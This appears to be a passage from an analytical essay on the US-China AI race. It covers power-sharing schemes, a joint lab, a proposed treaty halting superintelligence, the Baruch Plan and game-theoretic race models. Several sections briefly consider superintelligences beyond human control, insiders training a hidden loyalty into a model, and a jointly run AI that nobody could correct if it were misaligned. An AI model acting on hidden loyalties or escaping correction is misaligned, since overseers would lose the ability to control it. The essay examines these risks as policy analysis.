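The third argument would still matter if alignment were solved, because an aligned AI could faithfully obey a tyrant. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that an organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people seeking to run it, and that it could lock in its own values for everyone. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power, but adds that if several people have such systems, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. Dividing power therefore avoids starting with an absolute ruler but increases the number of people who might try to become one.

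The prospect of a coalition restrains the actors. Millidge stresses that an actor that can beat any single rival may still lose to three of them together. He thinks this restraint works only if the actors have roughly equal power, and that it helps if they deal with one another repeatedly and remember who cheated.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of whether rivals would survive long enough to check anyone. The leading AI ends up alone if

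attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3. The runner-up is ready on day 18, and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the leader wins long before the runner-up can do anything. Extra rivals make an attack less attractive because the attacker has to defeat all of them, and so does uncertainty about who is ahead, since an AI that may be second has more reason to spend its time on defence.

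If attacks take days and lags last months, which is one of their own examples, the chance of a single survivor in this model is at least 92%. That is bad news for anyone hoping for a balance among AIs, but less worrying for a country like China, because in the model the second AI has no defence until its development is complete, and China already has nuclear weapons.

Even misaligned rivals might restrain one another to people's benefit. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines several superintelligences that care nothing for people and are too strong for any government to punish. Each can take what it likes from the people in its own area. If it takes everything, people move to a rival's area and produce there instead, so a patient system takes less. It holds back when

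*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The system gets *S* by taking everything once, then *s* in each later period, after people have left. If it takes a moderate share instead, it gets *T* every period. It values the next period's income at *δ* times this period's, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the system takes the moderate share as long as *δ* is at least a half.

The restraint comes from people's ability to leave. If the systems collude, or people can't move, people face a monopolist. Thompson thinks even a monopolist would leave them enough to keep producing, but they would be worse off. The model also depends on superintelligences wanting something from people. Thompson argues superintelligences would leave routine production to people and use their own capacity for harder work. That may be wrong if a machine can do the routine work for less than it costs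 to keep a person alive.

The point about exit is more convincing for human holders. A country that rents its AI from the United States still depends on foreigners, but if it can threaten to switch to a Chinese supplier of similar quality, neither supplier can demand as much from it as a monopolist could. But the two suppliers can also quietly agree on prices or territory. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) criticises reliance on one aligned system because nothing would be left to correct it. It also accepts that several actors may collude, deadlock or race to the bottom, and that decentralisation guarantees nothing by itself.

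### Less to lose

Fear of conquest gives rivals their strongest reasons to skimp on safety or strike first, a danger that *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also raises. A future in which no one can take over removes that fear, but only if the rivals believe they are safe.

Coming second is a minor loss only once a pluralist outcome is secure. Until then, a lead might still become decisive, and the best way for a runner-up to prevent this is to stay close behind, so that the leader has little time to use its advantage. Someone who wants a shared future can therefore have a strong reason to race. The argument gives grounds to expect a stable balance to be calmer than today's contest, but it doesn't include a calm way to reach that balance.

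Ordinary commercial pressure would remain in any case. American AI companies already compete fiercely, and none of them needs to fear conquest by another.

### A balance that leaves people out

Even if many AIs keep one another in check, people might control none of them, in which case Washington and Beijing would both have come second to the AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect autonomous superintelligences to shape the future more or less exclusively. Millidge pictures humans "sitting on the sidelines" because they think and communicate too slowly to take part, though he hopes brain implants might help. He also thinks the AIs may cooperate so well that they merge, possibly into a singleton.

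People could perhaps keep some influence by choosing sides. A comment under *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes two superintelligences in conflict, both beyond human control but so evenly matched that human help decides which one wins. This influence would be precarious and would probably disappear when the conflict ended.

Millidge concludes that as many of the AIs as possible should be aligned, so that the population as a whole is friendly even if some members are not. Governments that want to remain in charge need more than that. A state holds advanced AI in a useful sense only if the AI does what the state wants, so a balance between the United States and China requires alignment to succeed in both countries. If each country independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 1%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 81%. In this case it helps if the two outcomes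 are linked. If both countries used the same method, and it worked either in both countries or in neither, the chance would stay at 90%.

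## The case for one joint project, or for building no superintelligence

A balance between the United States and China would leave each government worrying about who was ahead. If the two built one system together, or agreed to build none, neither would come second. Both ideas require a deal between a leader and a runner-up over a technology that could overwhelm either of them. The United States offered the Soviet Union such a deal in 1946, and it failed.

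### One laboratory for two countries

Copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, so a leader could let a runner-up catch up at once by sharing its best one. Goldstein and Salib (2025) build their proposal on this fact in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They think the country in second place could be annihilated in a war, and like Katzke and Futerman, they fear that the race could start one. But they consider disarmament a nonstarter, because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, while giving up frontier AI also means losing the medicines and wealth it would have brought.

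Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory so good that neither country could do better alone. A simple promise to share models wouldn't work, because either side could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge their talent and intellectual property, and both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory. It would train one base model and fine-tune it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

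The equal split is the hardest part for the leader to accept. Suppose the United States had 11 times as many chips for running models as the other country, the lead in computing power that Anthropic thinks tighter export controls could bring. The United States would have to give up 5 of its 11 units to leave both countries with 6, and it would agree to that only if it were very afraid of the race.

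The joint laboratory doesn't entirely solve the credibility problem either. It stays ahead only if both governments give it their best chips and researchers. A secret national project could copy everything the laboratory learned and add something of its own. Goldstein and Salib propose no inspections, but someone would have to count each country's chips.

If a joint project did work, each country would have its own copy of the model and its own chips to run it on. Neither could switch off the other's copy, so both would have meaningful access to advanced AI, at least until they needed the next model.

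### One AI with two constituencies

A more radical idea is a single superintelligence that acts for both the United States and China. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) argues that the two countries should agree to share future power while neither knows which would otherwise win. In the comments on that post, OscarD suggested that they build a joint "consensus" AI and give each country some influence in its *moral parliament*.

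The term comes from work on how to act when unsure which moral view is right. The agent imagines a parliament where each view has delegates in proportion to its weight, and does what the delegates would settle on. In the consensus AI, the delegates would represent American and Chinese values, weighted as the two governments had agreed.

Suppose the AI has to settle two questions, and each country divides ten points between them according to how much it cares about each one. The United States puts 9 on the first and 1 on the second, and China does the reverse. If they split the difference on both questions, each country gets 5 points' worth of what it wants, compared with 9 if each gets its way on the question it cares about more.

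One way to apply the weights is to multiply each country's points by its weight and decide each question in favor of the country with the larger product. If the United States has 60% of the weight and China 40%, the United States wins the first question by 5.4 to 0.4, and China wins the second by 3.6 to 0.6. China would still win the second question as long as the American weight stayed below 90%. A runner-up could therefore accept a small share and still get what matters most to it.

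China does much worse if both countries care most about the same question. If both put 9 points on the first question, the United States wins both questions with its 60% of the votes. Drawing lots in proportion to the weights would give China a 40% chance on each. The runner-up would therefore have to bargain over the voting rule as well as its share of the votes.

Two separate AIs could also make a *moral trade*, an exchange that leaves parties with different values each better off by their own values. OscarD expects this to be easier within a single agent, and worries that two agents might resort to threats, war or a wasteful scramble for resources in space. Two agents would each have a motive to exaggerate their demands and would have to trust each other to deliver, whereas a single agent could know both sets of values and carry out both halves of the trade itself.

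But much of the hard bargaining would happen earlier, when the governments negotiated the weights. In the version OscarD prefers, the governments would try to avoid this by agreeing on a process of moral reflection, training the AI on plenty of Western and Chinese texts, and letting it act on its conclusions. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would prove it right. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of being vindicated, both may prefer this to a guaranteed half. But the two chances can't add up to 140%, so at least one government would be overestimating its own, and would discover this too late to back out.

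Michael Dickens replied in the same discussion that if the two countries were ever this willing to cooperate, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. A misaligned joint AI would serve neither country, however carefully they had chosen the weights.

### A verified halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company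 caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

Their draft limits the number of computing operations that developers may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

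The limits are enforceable because large training runs need a lot of chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters might have to move to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Reaching it sooner would take a cluster large enough that it had to be declared.

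Limits on chips alone wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research towards more capable general models. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough that interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers could help expose violations.

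China would get unusually good terms for a runner-up. The treaty's governing council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The MIRI researchers list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. Countries outside the treaty would do much worse, since its members would try to stop them from getting large numbers of AI chips. South Korea or Germany could join, but might have no vote on the council.

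The researchers acknowledge that inspections under their treaty might catch a country that cheats but couldn't stop one that openly withdrew. With its chips still in place, that country could quickly start building superintelligence. A new method that needed much less computing power could also defeat the whole system. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that a halt might not last as long as it needs to.

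Some of these problems have become worse since they wrote the draft. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 achieve what took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek used for V3, a model then near the state of the art. The researchers also wanted the halt to come before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI. A treaty signed now would probably need lower limits and more intrusive inspections.

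*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a more politically modest option, a treaty that restricts development only if models come too close to being able to cause global threats. Governments could sign this without giving up anything immediately. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the restrictions might start too late.

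### What the United States offered in 1946

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing it at the United Nations, presented the terms on 14 June 1946. His speech, available as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its know-how only after the system of control was working. No country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment for violations.

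The trouble was the order of the steps. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium early on, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have quit partway through after giving up very little.

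Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe, so it refused to disarm before controls were in place. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

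An obvious lesson of the Baruch Plan is that the offer should have been fairer. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned it as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

Even a fairer plan might have failed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspections could have been thorough enough to reassure the Americans without seeming to threaten Soviet survival.

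A runner-up compares an offer with what it expects to get by refusing. Stalin had reason to refuse Baruch's plan because he expected to build his own bomb, which he had by August 1949. A Chinese government that expects to close a seven-month gap has a similar reason to refuse any deal that makes the gap permanent. Aschenbrenner's plan is to offer China a deal once American victory is clear, but China could refuse for the same reason unless it has no hope by then of catching up or fighting back.

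The MIRI draft is more even-handed, since both countries would declare their chips by the same deadline, but it would halt the race while the United States had better models and more chips. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would give China the same model at the same time, so the harder task is persuading the United States, which is ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI may be harder to share than the bomb because extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

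Current diplomacy is far more modest than any of these plans. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS at Tsinghua University. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described an accelerating race. But policy can change quickly. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States was officially proposing to put the most dangerous atomic work under international control.

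### Capture, enforcement and the end of a halt

A joint project is a kind of monopoly. A few insiders might train a hidden loyalty to themselves into both national versions of the model, or the two governments might use the project to dominate everyone else. Defenders usually reply that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues expect that on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Two governments that distrust each other and watch every training run would probably guard against insiders better than a company's board, but this wouldn't protect other countries if the two governments agreed to dominate them.

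The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American study on which Baruch based his plan, proposed that the international authority spread its atomic plants among countries, so that no country would be left defenceless if the authority collapsed. Goldstein and Salib's equal division of models and chips could protect the United States and China in the same way. A consensus AI offers no such fallback, because the two countries could not divide it if the deal collapsed. OscarD sees an advantage in this, since the AI would enforce the deal itself. But if the AI were misaligned or someone had taken control of it, nobody would be able to correct it.

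A halt has a different problem, which is enforcement. Baruch's critics thought he overestimated the importance of the veto, since if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by war, whatever the United Nations decided. The same would be true of the MIRI treaty. Its council could act against a small country, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Each would therefore have to rely on its own ability to detect a violation by the other and respond in time. Concentrating chips at known sites would make them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

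Enforcement also means monitoring data centres and researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. The MIRI researchers accept this risk because they think superintelligence in a few hands would make permanent authoritarian rule much more likely. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight as safeguards, but a government that already represses its critics may not respect either.

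They would lift the halt only after alignment research had a record of success over several years and an established consensus on which methods work. They also suggest that a globally monitored project should build whatever comes next, so a successful halt could end in joint development. If the treaty collapsed first, the race would resume, and the country with the most chips and the best researchers would probably lead. Both countries would have reason to prepare for this by keeping their research teams together, and each might take the other's preparations as a sign that it was about to leave the treaty.

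## How the fear of coming second makes a race more dangerous

If a runner-up is desperate enough to gamble on a badly tested system, the leader has to cut corners too to stay in front. Even a leader that is sure to win is therefore safer if second place looks bearable to the runner-up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a small mathematical model of such a race, which many later papers build on.

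### Lead divided by enmity

In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

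Each team rates its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called *enmity*, measures how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that fears conquest has high enmity even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the runner-up can do one of two things:

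- *Stay behind.* The leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up.
- *Overtake.* The runner-up has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety level must be slightly below *s* − Δ. Winning at that level is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The runner-up stays behind as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. A higher level would tempt the runner-up to overtake, and a lower one would add risk for nothing. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

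| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff, leader | Expected payoff, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

If enmity is 0.4 and the leader raised its safety level from 0.5 to 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.6 to the runner-up, compared with 0.48 for staying behind, so it would overtake the leader. The leader would then have to cut its own precautions to get back in front.

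Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) confirms it with a more general model in which luck also affects who wins. As luck matters less, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/*e*.

The leader wins in every row of the table, but its expected payoff is five times as high when enmity is 0.2 as when it is 1. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but their derivation depends only on the runner-up's, so a leader that didn't much mind losing would still run an 80% risk of disaster against a desperate rival.

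### More teams and more knowledge

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. When *μ* is close to 0, cutting corners decides everything, and no team takes any precautions. When *μ* is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
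|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge also adds danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. If it learns that a rival is close, it knows that giving up a little safety could decide the race. In their model, the race was always safest when teams didn't know their own capability. When they did, whether knowing their rivals' capability too made the race safer depended on enmity and on how much skill mattered.

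Emery-Xu and colleagues find that with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly always decides the race. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, mostly because a runner-up that knows it is far behind may give up.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

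In all of these models, the teams choose a safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Laboratories and governments can change course from month to month, so this model is probably a better guide to the present race than the older warning about too much information. The older result may matter again near the end of a race, if there is no time left to respond.

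### When two states can race or pause

States rarely choose a precise safety level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make development completely safe. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely and −*C* if there is a disaster. *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. *C* is the harm from losing control of the AI, which can be much greater than 1.

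If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. Racing also makes a state faster, which improves its chance of beating a rival that pauses. Depending on the gap between the states and on how much they fear disaster, they end up in one of four "strategic worlds":

| World | What the states do | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | The states are close, and disaster seems little worse than defeat |
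| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races | The states are close, and disaster seems clearly worse than defeat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the runner-up races | The gap is wide, and the runner-up doesn't fear disaster enough to give up |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Disaster seems so bad that racing isn't worth it for either |

Their formulas show how much the states must fear disaster to end up in each world. *C* measures how far disaster is below total defeat, as a multiple of the gap between total defeat and victory. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck plays a fairly small part (*σ* = 0.1). If *C* is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does.

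The two thresholds are far apart because a pause reduces the risk of disaster much more if the rival pauses too. When one state pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing, but this also raises the risk of disaster from zero to 12%. When one state races, the other can reduce the risk only from 15% to 12% by pausing, and its own chance of winning drops to 18%, so it will pause only if it is extremely afraid of disaster.

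A clear lead changes the result. If the leader is ahead by twice the speed that racing adds, it wins 95% of the time when both pause, and it has no reason to race. The runner-up can raise its own chance from 5% to 18% by racing, and it will race unless *C* is above 3.9. Its racing then creates a danger for the leader that the leader can't remove by being careful itself.

Raising the value of second place makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning (*W* falls from 1 to 0.7), the thresholds for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9.

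The high disaster costs that Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from Armstrong's model are mostly a change of units. If winning is rescaled to 1 and disaster to 0, a rival's safe success is worth 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*), so enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). *W* and *C* affect the boundaries between the four worlds only through this number. For level states in the example, a mutual pause can hold if enmity is below about 0.39, and each state pauses regardless of what the other does if it is below about 0.10. A government that comes to fear disaster more therefore has lower enmity, even if it thinks no better of its rival.

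### What the 15% figure does

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The surveys are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't measure how much danger a race adds, and no survey could justify the assumption that a pause makes the next system completely safe.

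The figure also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. A higher figure makes racing more dangerous and more effective at the same time, with a rather odd result. For two level states, with the other assumptions unchanged, the thresholds become:

| Assumed risk from racing | A mutual pause can hold if *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
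| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes it easier to keep an agreement to pause, but much harder for one actor to stop racing on its own. This depends on the assumption that cutting corners increases speed in exact proportion to the danger. If racing added a lot of danger but little speed, the case for stopping alone would be far stronger.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that even an enormous shared disaster would not deter anyone once a race is under way. In simplified form, suppose the rival is about to deploy its AI and will do so in any case, with a probability *p* of a disaster that costs everyone *D*. Going first instead is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, where *V* is the value of winning. Letting the rival go first is worth (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*, where *S* is the value of second place. The difference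 is

(1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*).

The disaster doesn't affect the state's choice because it is equally likely either way. The state goes first whenever winning is better than coming second, even if both are terrible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the firms don't race forever if the risk is high enough, because when one pauses, the other has a reason to pause too.

The disagreement is about whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right about China, Tan's model fits better, and warnings about the size of the catastrophe will do little to slow either country. Raising the value of second place would still help, because *S* remains in the formula when *D* drops out.

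### Disasters that spare the rival

All these models assume that a disaster hits everyone alike. That is reasonable for human extinction, but a smaller failure might ruin the company or country that caused it and leave its rivals free to learn from the mistake.

This possibility makes waiting more attractive. Suppose a failure of the leader's AI leaves the runner-up with an outcome worth 0.5 instead of 0. In Armstrong's comparison, the leader can then maintain a safety level of (Δ + 0.5)/(*e* + 0.5). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that is about 0.47, more than twice the original 0.2. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Second place then has some value even if nobody guarantees the runner-up anything. This advantage disappears if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to try again.

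### Governments, laboratories and their staff

Levels of enmity vary within a country. On the day Bessent ruled out a pause, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to a race he considered reckless. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development.

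Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politics also influences governments. A president facing an election may care more about seeming to fall behind this year than about a disaster that might happen after they leave office. The country can then race even if most of its people would prefer a pause.

Companies within a country also race one another. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this takes 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen in their joint interest, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Gan attributes roughly 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for commercial leadership, and most of the rest to each laboratory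 ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

These figures come from a scenario in which Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. Still, the figures suggest that commercial rivalry could keep the race dangerous even if relations with China improved. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that, with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when each expects human-level AI to leave it worse off on average.

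### How people behave when they fall behind

The teams in Armstrong's model know exactly how dangerous their own systems are, but real developers disagree about the danger. Those who underestimate it take fewer precautions and are more likely to finish first. A government that understands the risk could still take it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

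Some experimental evidence suggests that competition affects people more than the size of the risk does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and get a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

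Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. They were much more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and its statistical significance depended on how they set it up.

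The players risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence about governments facing a shared catastrophe. But it gives a reason to doubt that better information about AI risk would be enough to calm a race, because when one player made an unsafe move, the other became more likely to make one too, whatever the odds.

### When a bigger lead makes the rival more desperate

In the formula Δ/*e*, doubling the lead (Δ) improves safety as much as halving enmity (*e*) does. The wide American lead that Anthropic wants would raise Δ, which improves safety if enmity stays the same. With enmity at 0.4, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 allows the leader's safety level to rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But if the measures that widen the lead convince the runner-up that the leader means to dominate it, and its enmity doubles to 0.8, the safety level falls to about 0.38.

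A wider gap can be dangerous even without this reaction. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that learn to make a technology safer over time and choose when to deploy it. Cutting corners is the runner-up's only way to win, but it takes that gamble only if enmity is high and it is capable enough to have a reasonable chance. In that case the shared risk falls if the runner-up catches up, whereas in Armstrong's model a dead heat is the most dangerous position. China is about seven months behind and can build nearly everything the United States can, so it looks more like a capable runner-up than a hopeless one. How dangerous that is depends on how much China fears an American victory.

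### Minding defeat less

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that enmity comes from existing rivalry and from how much power the new technology would give its owner. They suppose that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. They add that even bitter rivals would have little reason to cut corners to build a slightly better tank.

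One way to lower enmity is for each side to object less to the other's values. If the Chinese government came to think that a future shaped by American AI would be 60% as good as one shaped by its own, its enmity would fall to 0.4, regardless of what the United States had promised. Such a change of mind might be a mistake, though, since some rivals would do terrible things if they won. It would also probably take years of good conduct to bring about, and the race may not last that long.

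The other way is to guarantee the loser something it values, which can work even if its opinion of the winner never improves. Suppose each side sees no value in whatever the other controls, so enmity is 1, and the lead is again 0.2. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If both agree that the winner will leave the loser a third of the prize, losing becomes half as good as winning, so enmity falls to 0.5 and the safety level rises to 0.4. The leader keeps only two thirds of the prize, but the prize is twice as likely to survive, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.27 and the runner-up's from 0 to about 0.13.

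Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, find a similar effect when AI companies promise part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the companies pledge half and value the causes as highly as their own success, enmity halves. They gain most from pledging when the race is most dangerous. Tan also recommends sharing the prize, and making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

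All these calculations assume that the winner keeps its promise. A promise lowers enmity only if the runner-up expects the leader to keep it after winning, and by then the leader may be strong enough to break it without consequences.

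## Whether a lead in AI can become permanent dominance

A leader can safely break its promises only if its rivals can no longer punish it. To reach that position, a leader with a head start of a few months has to turn it into a large lead in capability, then use that capability to gain power over its rivals before they catch up. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage sometimes argue carefully for one of these steps and assume the other.

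### From months to multiples

The value of a head start depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every *D* months and the runner-up follows the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

With a six-month lead, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
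| 1 month | 64 times |

The faster rates in the table have some basis in estimates of software progress. Sytsma cites an estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. The same work suggests that automating AI research could speed this up three to six times, to a doubling every one to two months.

None of these advantages grows over time if both sides keep doubling at the same rate. A leader that is 64 times ahead today will still be 64 times ahead next year, and the runner-up will still be six months behind. The ratio widens without limit only if the doublings keep getting faster.

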